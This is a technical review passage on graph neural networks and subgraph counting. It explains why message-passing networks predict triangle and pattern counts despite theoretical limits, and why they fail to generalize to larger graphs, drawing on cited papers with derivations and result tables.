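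## Why do ordinary networks often predict counts that theory says they cannot compute?

No message-passing network can count triangles on all graphs. Yet GIN accounts for about 88% of the variance in triangle counts on the ten-node random graphs of Chen and colleagues, and ordinary networks predict the counts of some patterns in molecules almost exactly. One explanation is that counts correlate with things message passing can compute, such as the number of edges. The other is that the impossibility proofs rely on pairs of graphs that have different counts but that message passing can't tell apart. Such pairs hardly ever occur in real data, so on many datasets the theorems don't rule out computing the exact count.

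### How much of a triangle count depends on edges and degrees

Each pair of nodes in the ten-node graphs shares an edge with probability $p = 0.3$. For such graphs, one can calculate how well a formula based only on edges and degrees predicts the number of triangles.

Let $X_e$ be 1 if the pair of nodes $e$ shares an edge and 0 if it doesn't. The triangle count $T$ is a sum over all 120 sets of three nodes, where each set contributes the product of its three $X$ values. Now write $X_e = p + Y_e$, so that $Y_e$ has mean 0 and variance $p(1-p) = 0.21$. Multiplying out the products gives

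$$T = 120p^3 + 8p^2\sum_{e} Y_e + p\sum_{\text{2-edge stars}} Y_e Y_f + \sum_{\text{triangles}} Y_e Y_f Y_g.$$

The last two sums run over every possible star and triangle among the ten nodes, whether or not the graph contains it. The factor 8 appears because each pair of nodes belongs to eight possible triangles. Probabilists call this way of writing the count a Hoeffding decomposition, and *Normal approximation for subgraph count in random hypergraphs* (2024) applies it to patterns in hypergraphs. The $Y$ values are independent with mean 0, so the three sums are uncorrelated and their variances add.

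| Part of the count | Number of terms | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges | 45 | $0.72^2 \times 45 \times 0.21 = 4.90$ | 66% |
| Pairs of edges that share a node | 360 | $0.3^2 \times 360 \times 0.21^2 = 1.43$ | 19% |
| Triangles | 120 | $120 \times 0.21^3 = 1.11$ | 15% |
| Total | | 7.44 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues measured a variance of 7.34 on their 5,000 graphs, which agrees well with the calculated 7.44.

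The single-edge part depends only on the number of edges $m$, so a straight line in $m$ explains 66% of the variance. The next part depends only on the nodes' degrees, and adding it brings the total to 85%. If one substitutes $Y_e = X_e - p$ back in, everything except the triangle sum simplifies to

$$\hat{T} = 0.3\,S - 0.72\,m + 3.24,$$

where $S$ is the number of 2-edge stars. Message passing can count edges and stars exactly, so it can compute this formula exactly. The typical error is about one triangle, on graphs that average 3.2.

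GIN's best error was 12% of the variance, slightly better than the formula's 15%. This is possible because message passing can compute more than degrees. For example, two layers are enough to multiply $d_u - 1$ by $d_v - 1$ for every edge $u$–$v$ and add up the results. Each product is the number of ways to extend the edge at both ends. If the two new nodes differ, this gives a path with three edges, and if they are the same node, it gives a triangle. So

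$$\sum_{\text{edges } uv}(d_u-1)(d_v-1) = (\text{3-edge paths}) + 3\,(\text{triangles}).$$

Message passing cannot compute either count on the right, but it can compute this combination. Adding the combination and $m^2$ to the formula lowers the unexplained share from 15% to about 10.5%. GIN's score lies between these two figures, and 2-IGN, which is no more expressive than GIN, reached 9.8% in its best run. A network could therefore match GIN's score without identifying any particular triangle.

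GCN, whose averaging hides much of the information about degrees, had a best error of 68%, about twice that of a linear function of the number of edges.

In larger random graphs, the edge count predicts the triangle count even better. With 100 nodes and the same $p$, it explains 96% of the variance. *Quantitative central limit theorems for exponential random graphs* (2025) relies on the same effect for any fixed pattern. Every edge belongs to nearly the same number of copies of the pattern, so the number of edges almost determines the number of copies. On the 100-node graphs, edges and stars together leave 1.8% of the variance in triangle counts unexplained. That would be a good score on most benchmarks, but it corresponds to a typical error of 39 triangles on graphs that average about 4,400.

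The coefficients in $\hat{T}$ depend on $p$ and on the number of nodes. On ten-node graphs with $p = 0.8$, the formula for $p = 0.3$ predicts about 46 triangles on average, but the true average is 61. A network that relies on such a correlation can therefore do well on graphs like its training graphs and fail when the density changes.

### Graphs where edges and degrees reveal less

If all the graphs in a dataset are random regular graphs of the same size and degree, $m$ and $S$ are the same for all of them. A message-passing network can then do no better than predicting the average count, as with the two triangles and the hexagon.

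The thinned regular graphs of Chen and colleagues are less uniform than this, because they come in four combinations of size and degree and have lost some of their edges. GIN's best triangle error on them was 0.47, almost four times its error on the ten-node graphs. Weaker correlations seem to explain some of this increase, but they can't explain all of it. By a rough calculation, the graphs with 10 and 15 nodes average about 8 and 7 triangles, while those with 20 and 30 nodes average about 2.5 each. Guessing the average for each number of nodes would therefore give an error of about 0.3, and 2-IGN's error was 0.26 in its best run. GIN did worse than its expressive power allows, so part of its error comes from training.

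Instead of raw counts, Vieira and colleagues use a score that compares a graph with random graphs of the same degrees. This comparison removes most of the information in the degrees. They trained message-passing networks on graphs from 11 random generators. They accepted a prediction if the scores for all eight connected patterns with three or four nodes had the right sign and were off by at most a quarter of the largest possible error.

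GIN and GraphSAGE each got 0 of 349 right on ordinary random graphs and 0 of 349 on random regular graphs. But both got all 349 right on "powerlaw cluster" graphs, whose generator is designed to add triangles. Vieira and colleagues found that the networks could often identify which generator a graph came from, but could rarely predict the differences between graphs from the same generator. So the networks had learned another correlation, between the style of a generator's graphs and their typical counts.

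Ganesan (2026) reports a similar effect for duplicate database records in *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*. Each record is a node joined to its attribute values, such as an email address or phone number, and the task is to detect whether a record shares at least $r$ values with another record of the same type. Ganesan proves that for $r \ge 2$, message passing cannot do this in general unless the network marks the record being checked. In preliminary training runs on random graphs with 60 records, however, networks without the mark partly succeeded. Ganesan attributes this to features that correlate with the planted duplicates, such as distinctive degree patterns around them. This is weaker evidence than the triangle results, because the task is detection rather than counting and Ganesan gives no figures for these runs.

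### Molecules with almost no hard pairs

Correlations usually leave some error, but on molecules the error can be close to zero. In *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025) trained an ordinary four-layer message-passing network on seven molecular datasets. The patterns, all with specific atom types, were trees with five or six nodes, patterns with six or seven nodes that include a cycle, and the 5-cycle. All were frequent in the data except the 5-cycle, which was less frequent. The network treated each possible count as a separate class, and the researchers tested it on the 20% of molecules held out from training.

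They report the average error relative to the true count (or to 1 if the true count is zero) and the AUC, which measures how well the network separates molecules with different counts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over 14 patterns. Its last two columns concern a property of the data that the next subsection explains.

| Dataset | Different molecules | Relative error | AUC | Atoms with identified neighbourhoods | Molecules in which all atoms have them |
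|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 0.007–0.167 | 0.80–0.95 | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| MCF-7 | 27,538 | 0.008–0.031 | 0.86–0.96 | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| ZINC | 11,994 | 0.005–0.029 | 0.90–1.00 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 41,122 | 0.001–0.021 | 0.88–0.98 | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| ogbg-molpcba | 429,802 | below 0.001 | 0.90–1.00 | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Peptides-func | 15,117 | 0.000–0.029 | 0.88–0.99 | 99.3% | 55.1% |
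| PCQM-Contact | 522,837 | 0.000–0.006 | 0.95–1.00 | 97.5% | 84.1% |

The relative errors are not comparable with the normalised errors in earlier sections, which divide by the spread of the counts. Dividing by the count itself is more lenient when counts are high and vary little. If every molecule had between 19 and 21 copies of a pattern, always answering 20 would give a relative error of at most about 0.05. Pellizzoni and colleagues don't include a baseline that uses only the numbers of atoms and bonds, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from correlations.

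One explanation for the accuracy is that the data contain no hard pairs, meaning graphs with different counts that a message-passing network cannot tell apart. Such pairs do exist in chemistry, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* mentions chemically different molecules that these networks cannot distinguish. One example is decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have ten carbon atoms. Decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings joined by a bond. Colour refinement gives both molecules the same colours, so message passing cannot count five-atom or six-atom rings correctly in both.

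A dataset is only a problem for message passing if it contains two graphs that message passing cannot tell apart. Pellizzoni and colleagues ran colour refinement, with atom and bond types as labels, on seven datasets that together contain about a million different molecules. After four rounds, the number of distinct colourings was at least 99.7% of the number of different molecules. When they ran the procedure until the colours stopped splitting, it distinguished all the different molecules in each dataset.

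Node labels make this easier but aren't always necessary. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran the same kind of check on 11 datasets. Three rounds of 1-WL identified every graph in ten of them and 96% of the graphs in MUTAG, a small set of molecules. A single round was enough for the five social network datasets, which have no node labels.

Random graphs without labels are also mostly easy to separate. The survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) gives a 1980 result on graphs chosen uniformly at random from all graphs with $n$ nodes: with probability greater than $1 - n^{-1/7}$, every node has its own colour after two rounds. This lower bound is only 28% for ten nodes and reaches 90% at ten million, although the true probability may be much higher.

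### Counting from a node's surroundings

Separating all the graphs in a dataset does not by itself give a useful counting method. For example, a dataset might contain only a triangle and a hexagon. Colour refinement separates them because one has three nodes and the other has six, but it gives all nine nodes the same colour, so a network gives them all the same vector. The network can still predict both triangle counts correctly if its readout learns to map three copies of this vector to one triangle and six copies to none. This rule fails on two separate triangles, which also give six copies.

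Pellizzoni and colleagues show that, in general, a network that relies only on telling whole graphs apart may have to memorise the answer for each graph, so they look for a condition on nodes instead. A set of graphs is $(\ell,k)$-identifiable if a node's colour after $\ell$ rounds always determines its $k$-hop neighbourhood, meaning all nodes within $k$ steps of it and all edges among them.

If this holds, a network with $\ell$ layers can count every pattern in which some node is within $k$ steps of all the others, both as a subgraph and as an induced subgraph. It works as follows:

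1. The $\ell$ layers give each node a vector that identifies its colour.
2. Since the colour determines the neighbourhood, it also determines how many copies of the pattern have this node in a chosen position. A small network at each node outputs that number.
3. The readout adds up the numbers and, if the pattern is symmetric, a constant factor corrects for counting copies more than once.

For triangles, one step is enough ($k=1$), because each node neighbours the other two. The method uses fixed local rules, so it can work on graphs of any size as long as no new colours appear.

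A six-atom ring with one nitrogen atom shows why the condition depends on the dataset. In a twelve-atom ring with two nitrogen atoms on opposite sides, every atom has the same colour as the corresponding atom in the small ring after any number of rounds. If the dataset contains only the small ring, a network can safely learn to count one six-atom ring for each atom with the nitrogen's colour. On the large ring, the same rule would count two six-atom rings where there are none.

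The last two columns of the table show how often the condition holds for $k = 3$ and $\ell = 5$. For $k = 1$, 2 and 3, two rounds more than the radius ($\ell = k+2$) identified over 97% of the neighbourhoods in every dataset, but the theorem requires all of them to be identified. In Peptides-func, whose molecules average 151 atoms, all neighbourhoods were identified in only 55% of the molecules for $k = 3$. One more round raised this to 91%. An ambiguous atom doesn't always cause an error, because two different neighbourhoods can contain the same number of copies of the pattern.

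The trained networks had four layers, so for patterns of radius 3, such as a six-atom ring, they had only one round more than the radius. After four rounds, the share of identified neighbourhoods for $k=3$ ranged from 85% in PCQM-Contact to 98% in ZINC. The networks' counts were still accurate, so either the remaining ambiguity rarely matters for these patterns or the networks also use correlations.

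The networks are also unlikely to be simply looking up colours. ZINC's 12,000 molecules contain about 278,000 atoms, which have 144,592 different colours after four rounds, so each colour occurs less than twice on average. A lookup table would have no entry for many of the atoms in new molecules, yet the network's errors on held-out molecules were at most 3%. The network must therefore have learned something that carries over from one colour to another.

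### A counting procedure for trees

The networks may be using an algorithm that message passing can imitate. The tree recursion described earlier counts homomorphisms, so it also includes cases where two pattern nodes map to the same graph node.

A technique called colour coding avoids this by assigning random colours to the graph's nodes and keeping only placements in which all the pattern's nodes have different colours. Nodes with different colours can't be the same node. Message passing cannot generate random colours, so Pellizzoni and colleagues use the colours from colour refinement instead. Their procedure has these steps:

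1. Run $l$ rounds of colour refinement, which takes $l$ layers.
2. For every node of the graph, check whether its label fits one of the leaves of the pattern.
3. Move up the pattern one level at a time. At each node, try every way of assigning different neighbours to the branches below. Each neighbour passes on the sets of colours that its branch has already used.
4. Discard an assignment if the colours clash, for example if two branches used the same colour. Otherwise, store the combined set of colours and the number of placements that produced it.

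A pattern of height $h$ takes $h$ more layers. The procedure finds every placement in which each node has a different colour from its grandchildren and any two nodes at least three steps apart in the pattern have different colours. The outer nodes of a star can share a colour because the procedure picks different neighbours for them directly, so it finds stars on every graph.

For other trees, the result depends on the graph. The triangle with a fourth node attached has two 3-edge paths, and both meet the conditions after one round. In a hexagon, all nodes have the same colour, so the procedure finds none of the six 3-edge paths. On ZINC and MCF-7, nearly all placements of the tested tree patterns met the conditions after three rounds.

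Pellizzoni and colleagues also tested whether networks can learn to count such trees when all graphs have the same degree sequence, and hence the same number of stars of every size. They generated 2,000 of these graphs, each with 32 nodes and 39 edges, and labeled each node with its degree. On five tree patterns that the theory covers, the mean absolute error was between 0.000 and 0.090. On a harder set, with 96 nodes and 120 edges per graph, it was between 0.000 and 0.138. Neither the number of edges nor the degree sequence can explain these results, since they didn't vary. But the labels made the patterns countable by design, so the test shows that a network can learn the counts when the conditions hold, but not how often they hold.

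The procedure does not explain every accurate count. For one tree pattern in Peptides-func, no placement met the conditions with any number of rounds, yet the relative error on this dataset was at most 0.029 for every pattern. Pellizzoni and colleagues leave open how networks count such patterns. For patterns with cycles, they suggest unrolling the pattern into a tree, but this can produce false positives.

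### Is more expressive power unnecessary?

Pellizzoni and colleagues conclude that graph neural networks almost never need more expressive power in practice, and Zopf reached a similar conclusion. This conflicts with the claim in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that expressive power is the main obstacle for properties that depend on counting rings. Colour refinement separates all the molecules in the seven datasets, so an inability to separate whole molecules can't be the obstacle there. The case is less clear for predictions about single atoms, because some neighbourhoods remain ambiguous.

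The conclusion is also much harder to support outside labelled molecules. Whole graphs can be easy to separate without labels, as in Zopf's unlabelled social networks, but neither paper measured how often colours identify neighbourhoods in unlabelled real-world graphs. The extra power clearly helped on the unlabelled synthetic graphs that Huang and colleagues used, where I²-GNN's error in counting triangles at each node was over a thousand times smaller than that of ordinary message passing.

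A trained network may not have learned a rule that works on new graphs, even where message passing can separate every graph. The graphs of Vieira and colleagues average about 1,700 nodes, a size at which colour refinement should separate nearly all ordinary random graphs, but their networks got none of the 349 right. Zopf found that colour refinement separated all the graphs in REDDIT-M-5K, a set of discussion threads in five classes, but the networks compared classified at most 60% correctly, even on the training data.

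Colour refinement separates all the molecules in the ZINC dataset, yet stronger networks still do better on it. Chen and colleagues compared networks that predict a chemical property of these molecules. GatedGCN-E, a message-passing network that takes bond types into account, had a mean absolute error of 0.074 on its training molecules and 0.282 on new ones. The best version of their own network, Deep LRP, had errors of 0.028 and 0.223. So GatedGCN-E fit its training molecules fairly well, and most of its error appeared only on new ones. Pellizzoni and colleagues suggest that stronger architectures may do better because they need fewer training examples or are easier to train.

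## Why do networks trained on small graphs miscount larger ones?

Researchers who want a network to count subgraphs in graphs too large for exact counting usually have to train it on small graphs, and it often fails on larger ones. Networks that are nearly perfect on graphs with 50 nodes can make very large errors on graphs with 100, even when they only have to count edges.

Networks trained on small graphs miscount larger ones in large part because small graphs don't determine the counting rule. Many weight settings count correctly on every training graph but give different answers on larger ones, so nothing in the training data favours the right one.

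### Two ways for a graph to grow

A random graph with 10 nodes and edge probability 0.3 has an expected average degree of 2.7 and about 3.2 expected triangles. With 100 nodes and the same edge probability, these rise to 29.7 and about 4,370. But if the edge probability falls to about 0.027, which keeps the average degree at 2.7, the 100-node graph has about 3.3 expected triangles, almost the same as the 10-node graph.

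In the first case, almost every node differs from those in training. If the nodes have no labels, a node's colour after one round of colour refinement is its degree. The largest possible degree in a ten-node graph is 9, and almost every node in the dense 100-node graph has at least 10 neighbours. In the second case, most degrees also occur in training, but the readout adds up ten times as many node vectors.

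Molecules grow roughly in the second way, because a carbon atom forms no more bonds in a large molecule than in a small one. Preferential attachment, a standard model of social networks, falls between the two. Each new node joins a fixed number of existing nodes and tends to pick those with many neighbours, so the average degree stays constant while the largest degree grows.

### Weights that fit every small graph and fail on every large one

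A $d$-layer message-passing network is known to give the same output to all nodes with the same colour after $d$ rounds. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any finite list of these colours and any choice of one number per colour, some network with $d+2$ layers outputs exactly those numbers. Its first $d$ layers record how many neighbours of each colour a node has, which gives every colour its own vector. The last two layers turn each vector into the chosen number. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't determine a network's outputs on colours missing from that data.

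Such a network can be small. If the nodes have no labels and at most six neighbours each, there are 924 possible colours after two rounds, and by their bound 61 units per layer are enough to set the output for each colour separately.

Now suppose that a $d$-layer network solves some task on graphs of every size, and that every large graph contains at least one node whose colour never occurs in the small training graphs. Yehudai and colleagues alter the network like this:

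1. On colours from the training graphs, a node outputs the same vector as before, plus an extra entry of 0.
2. On all other colours, it outputs a vector of zeros, plus an extra entry of 1.
3. The readout adds up the node vectors, and the final layer multiplies the extra entry by a huge constant and adds it to the prediction.

The extra entry is 0 for all small graphs, so the altered network still makes perfect predictions on them. It is at least 1 for all large graphs, so the predictions there can be wrong by any amount. The alteration adds at most three layers.

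For 2-edge stars, training on graphs with degrees up to 6 determines a node's contribution only for those degrees. Beyond degree 6, the output of the ReLU construction above grows linearly, so a node of degree 12 would contribute 45 stars instead of 66. A network that assigned that node −1,000 stars would fit the training graphs equally well.

A second theorem, for predictions about single nodes, shows that the troublesome colours need only be rare in training, not absent. For example, if training graphs have 40 to 50 nodes, test graphs have 100, and all have edge probability 0.3, then fewer than 0.1% of the training nodes have 25 or more neighbours, but about 87% of the test nodes do. Some weights are therefore wrong on fewer than 0.1% of the training nodes but on about 87% of the test nodes.

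Both theorems assume that message passing can solve the task, so they cover edges and stars, but triangles only on collections of graphs where the colours determine the count. Yehudai and colleagues do not treat stronger networks such as PPGN. The argument should carry over, since these networks sort nodes or pairs of nodes into even finer colours, and larger graphs also contain new colours of this kind.

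The theorems prove that bad weights exist, but not that training finds them. Unseen colours also don't always cause miscounts. For example, message-passing networks count patterns accurately in held-out ZINC molecules, which must contain many new colours. A network can handle a new colour that is similar enough to colours from training. The risk comes from colours that are far from all of those, such as a degree of 40 when almost all training degrees were below 25.

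### Testing on graphs twice as large

To see which weights ordinary training finds, Yehudai and colleagues used tasks that a single set of weights can solve for graphs of every size. In some tasks, a "student" network was trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network with random weights. In others, the network was trained to predict the number of edges or each node's degree. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and edge probability 0.3.

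The networks learned all these tasks on graphs like the training graphs. The table shows their errors on graphs with 100 nodes. With edge probability 0.3, the average degree is about twice that of the training graphs, and with 0.15 it is about the same. All the networks have three layers. The errors are scaled differently for different tasks, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Network | Average degree about 30 | Average degree about 15 |
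|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | Message passing with sums | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |
| Number of edges | GIN | 420,000 | 6.7 |
| Degree of each node | Message passing with sums | 348 | 0.0012 |
| Degree of each node | GIN | 73 | 0.33 |
| Teacher's output for the graph | Message passing with sums | 18,000 | 0.04 |
| Teacher's output for the graph | GIN | 5,487 | 0.04 |

In the third column, the standard deviation of the error across training runs is about as large as the average or larger, but the gap between the two columns is very large in every row. The failure on edges is the most surprising, because the network only has to add up the degrees and halve the total, and extending a straight line from small degrees would give exactly the right answer.

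Other runs varied size and density separately. With a constant edge probability, the student's error kept growing as the test graphs grew, up to 500 nodes. The student did much better on large graphs when the edge probability was lowered to keep the average degree constant. On test graphs of 100 nodes with edge probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was smallest at 0.15, where the degrees are closest to those in training. So the number of nodes mattered much less than the degrees, which fits the earlier finding that PPGN and I²-GNN fail on denser graphs of the same size.

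Small graphs can also be unfamiliar to a network trained on larger ones. Student networks trained on graphs with 190 to 200 nodes did far worse on 50-node graphs than those trained on graphs with 90 to 100 nodes.

Adding layers made the errors larger. In one harder task, predicting the size of the largest clique, going from one layer to three raised the error from 402 to 2,325 on denser test graphs, but only from 96 to 119 on graphs adjusted to keep the degrees similar. Each extra layer splits the nodes into more colours, so a larger share of the colours in a new graph did not appear in the training graphs.

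### Triangles in larger graphs

Results on triangle counting are harder to interpret, because most of the networks tested cannot count triangles correctly in all graphs, even small ones. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) introduced a widely used test called TRIANGLES. It has 30,000 training graphs with 4 to 25 nodes, and the networks also receive each node's degree as input. One test set has graphs of the same sizes as the training graphs, and another has graphs with up to 100 nodes. There are ten possible counts, so random guessing is right 10% of the time.

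| Network | Accuracy, 4 to 25 nodes | Accuracy, up to 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46% | 23% |
| GIN | 50% | 22% |
| GIN with top-k pooling | 47% | 18% |
| ChebyGIN | 66% | 30% |
| ChebyGIN, also trained to find the nodes in triangles | 88% | 48% |
| GIN, told which nodes are in triangles | 94% | 85% |
| ChebyGIN, told which nodes are in triangles | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Partway through the network, top-k pooling scores the nodes and drops those with low scores. ChebyGIN is a version of GIN in which each layer also uses information from nodes several steps away.

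The counts fall into the same ten classes at both sizes, so the larger graphs don't require answers outside the training range, but the networks must find a few triangles among many more nodes. Their readout adds a further difficulty because it takes the maximum over the nodes for each entry of the vector, not the sum. As a result, GCN, GIN and ChebyGIN without pooling give the same output for two separate copies of a graph as for one copy, although the two copies contain twice as many triangles. No training data could correct that, so part of the drop comes from the architecture.

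The results in the last two rows of the table are less impressive than they look, because the networks there receive a weight for each node, equal to its number of triangles divided by the total over all nodes. That total is three times the number of triangles $T$, so any node in exactly one triangle has weight $1/(3T)$, which reveals $T$. These rows do suggest that the networks would generalize to larger graphs much better if they could first discard the irrelevant nodes. ChebyGIN, which was trained to do this without being given the weights (fifth row), still lost 40 percentage points.

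*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of architectures on random graphs with communities, which are groups of nodes with their own typical patterns of connection. The networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, then predicted triangle counts for graphs of 250 to 400 nodes and 550 to 700 nodes.

On graphs of the training sizes, only three of the nine architectures did well: GIN, GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion (NSD). GPS combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes, and NSD learns a separate linear map for the messages along each edge. GIN failed on larger graphs, while GPS and NSD stayed accurate. NSD ran out of memory on the largest ones, however. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that ordinary message-passing networks overfit to the sizes of their training graphs.

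GIN's failure is more convincing than the success of GPS and NSD, because the score is the absolute error divided by the average number of nodes. In random graphs with a constant average degree, the expected number of triangles barely changes with size. If the larger graphs in this test kept the degrees of the smaller ones, a network that always guessed the same number would have about the same absolute error on 625 nodes as on 125, so its score would be about five times better on the larger graphs. GPS and NSD may well have learned a better rule than GIN, but a constant score doesn't establish that.

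GraphDETR has to find every copy of a pattern and mark its nodes, which is a stricter task than giving a total. *End-to-End Subgraph Detection with GraphDETR* (Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2026) combined this detector with four graph networks and trained it to find cycles of length 3 to 8 in 40-node graphs. On new graphs of that size, its average precision for exactly marked cycles was between 92% and 97%. All four versions did much worse on larger graphs, although those using GPS or NeuralWalker, a network that reads random walks through the graph, declined slightly more slowly than those using GCN or GIN.

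This design can work on large graphs. Among separate detectors trained on 200-node graphs, with longer cycles to find, the NeuralWalker version reached 92% and the GPS version 84%, while GCN and GIN stayed near 42%. The GPS version kept performing well on five-node cliques in graphs far larger than its training graphs. The detector's fixed number of output slots could also explain part of the drop in performance on cycles, since it cannot output more copies than it has slots.

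### Adding larger graphs to the training set

The most direct remedy is to train on graphs of more sizes. Yehudai and colleagues trained student networks on graphs with at least 40 nodes, raised the maximum size from 50 towards 150 nodes, and tested on graphs with 150 nodes. The error fell as the maximum approached the test size.

Training on varied small graphs did not fix the problem by itself. In another test, networks learned to count edges in preferential-attachment graphs with 10 to 50 nodes and were then tested on graphs with up to 500. The average degree in these graphs stays close to eight at any size, so most nodes have degrees similar to those in training, but networks with two or three layers still got worse as the graphs grew. Only the few best-connected nodes have degrees far outside the training range, but the readout sums over all nodes, so large errors on a few of them can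 make the total inaccurate. For a network with a single linear layer, varying the ratio of nodes to edges in training provably makes it learn the correct rule, but this guarantee does not extend to deeper networks.

A few labelled large graphs helped far more. Yehudai and colleagues added one, five or ten graphs with 100 nodes to the small training graphs and gave them as much weight in training as all the small ones together. They also tried self-supervised training, in which the network learns from targets computed from the graph itself, so the large graphs need no labels. The target for each node was the number of nodes at each level of the tree formed by listing its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. For graphs without labels, these are the numbers of walks with one, two and three steps from the node. They trained the network on this task with small and large graphs, then froze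 it and trained only a final part on the labelled graphs.

The next table gives the errors on 100-node graphs with twice the average degree of the training graphs.

| Labelled large graphs | Self-supervised training first | Number of edges | Degree of each node | Teacher's output, graph | Teacher's output, node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1,900,000 | 363 | 30,000 | 3,311 |
| 0 | yes | 1,900,000 | 1,580 | 809 | 4.4 |
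| 1 | no | 679 | 0.27 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1 | yes | 2,528 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 10 | no | 43 | 0.018 | 25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | yes | 79 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 0.002 |

One labelled graph cut the edge-counting error by a factor of almost 3,000, and ten cut it by a factor of over 40,000. Even with ten, the error was about eight times the 5.1 that the same kind of network reached on graphs with familiar degrees.

Self-supervised training worked well on the teacher's tasks but mostly made results worse on the two counting tasks. This is odd, because the number of one-step walks from a node is its degree, so the network had been trained to predict degrees on large graphs. The likely cause is the final part of the network, which was trained only on small graphs in the rows without large labelled ones and had to extrapolate to vectors outside its training data. Most of the error in Campi and colleagues' experiment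 with sparse and dense graphs also came from the step between the vector and the count.

Self-supervised training brought modest gains on real data. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in each of seven classification datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 70.0% on held-out small graphs. Self-supervised training raised accuracy on the large graphs to 67.5%.

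In these datasets, class proportions as well as colours can change with graph size. On NCI1, a set of molecules, small and large graphs have similar colours after two rounds, yet accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. One class makes up 62% of the small graphs but only 19% of the large ones, which could account for much of the drop.

Ordinary algorithms count small patterns such as triangles quickly, so labelling a few large graphs is often practical. But the ten labelled graphs had the same size and density as the test graphs, so these results don't show that the networks would count correctly on graphs with 500 nodes.

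### Predicting frequencies instead of counts

Another option is to change the numbers the network works with so that large graphs look like small ones. At a constant edge probability of 0.3, the number of triangles rises steeply with the number of nodes, but the triangle density (the share of three-node sets that form a triangle) stays at about 0.027.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, tested on random graphs whether a model fitted to small graphs works on larger ones. They generated each graph's edges with a probability $p$ drawn between 0.15 and 0.85, and the model had to predict $p^3$, the expected triangle density, from the graph alone. The model was a linear formula in three normalised features, the densities of edges, 2-edge stars and triangles, fitted only on graphs with ten nodes. When they applied it unchanged to graphs with 25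 to 200 nodes, its error fell as the graphs grew. A larger graph contains more triples of nodes, so its densities are better estimates of the underlying probabilities.

For comparison, they fitted a second linear model with a separate weight for each of the 120 possible triangles among ten numbered nodes. Because this model is defined only for ten nodes, they applied it to larger graphs by averaging its predictions over many random sets of ten nodes. It also improved with size but remained less accurate than the first model throughout.

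This experiment did not train a graph neural network, and the triangle density was among the model's inputs. It therefore shows that a rule based on densities carries over to larger graphs, but not that a network trained on small graphs would learn such a rule.

The right normalisation also depends on how the graphs grow. If the average degree stays at 2.7, the share of possible edges that are present falls from 0.3 at ten nodes to 0.027 at 100, so a network that receives edge densities would again be given values outside its training range. Dividing by the number of nodes works better for such graphs because their average degree stays constant. No single normalisation is safe for a model that must handle both graphs that grow at constant density and graphs that grow at constant average degree.

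Tahmasebi and Weber also prove how much training data is needed to learn a rule that holds at every larger size. They write the quantity to predict as a weighted sum of normalised pattern frequencies, where the weights are the same at all sizes and must be estimated in training. If the weight on complex patterns falls only as a power of their size, reaching a given accuracy at all larger sizes can take exponentially more training graphs than reaching it at the training size alone. This is because the number of different patterns with $k$ edges grows roughly like $k^k$, and the effect of all of them can show up in large graphs. No architecture or training method can avoid this in the worst case. If the weights fall fast enough, the extra training graphs are not needed. Predicting a single triangle density is an easy case, since it involves no pattern with more than three edges.

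Exact counts remain difficult even with a good estimate of the triangle density. A graph with ten nodes has 120 possible triangles, so an error of 0.001 in the density puts the count off by 0.12, and rounding still gives the exact number. A graph with 200 nodes has 1,313,400 possible triangles, so the same error puts the count off by about 1,300.

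## Does more expressive power take more training data?

A network trained on small graphs can fail on larger ones because the training data don't determine its answers on them. This can also happen when the training and test graphs are the same size. The more functions a network can compute, the more of them fit the same training set, including functions that miscount new graphs. For counting, more expressive networks need more data if they can give every graph an arbitrary answer, but this is much less true of networks that apply one rule at every node and add up the results.

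### Recalling graphs and adding up nodes

The sample complexity of a family of networks is the number of training examples that ensures, with high probability, that every network in the family does about as well on new examples as on the training examples. For networks that output numbers, theorists estimate it from the pseudo-dimension. Suppose one picks some graphs and a threshold for each. If changing the weights can put the outputs above or below these thresholds in every possible combination, the answers for some of the graphs reveal nothing about the others. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of graphs for which this is possible. Pellizzoni and colleagues use the standard result that, for a pseudo-dimension $P$, an allowed gap $\varepsilon$ between training and test error and a failure probability $\delta$, about

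$$\frac{P + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

training examples are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The comparison is between two message-passing networks that can count subgraphs. The first stores an answer for each whole graph in a set. It gives each graph its own position in a long vector, and a final linear layer holds one answer per position. This works whenever colour refinement distinguishes all the graphs in the set. The stored answers can be arbitrary, so the pseudo-dimension equals the number of graphs. Training the network on a thousand of them therefore does not determine its answer for another graph in the set.

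The other network assigns a number $w_i$ to every node of colour $i$, and its readout adds up these numbers. If a graph $G$ has $x_i(G)$ nodes of colour $i$, the output is

$$f(G) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(G).$$

This is a linear function of the $x_i$, so the pseudo-dimension is at most the number of distinct colours plus one, regardless of the number or size of the graphs.

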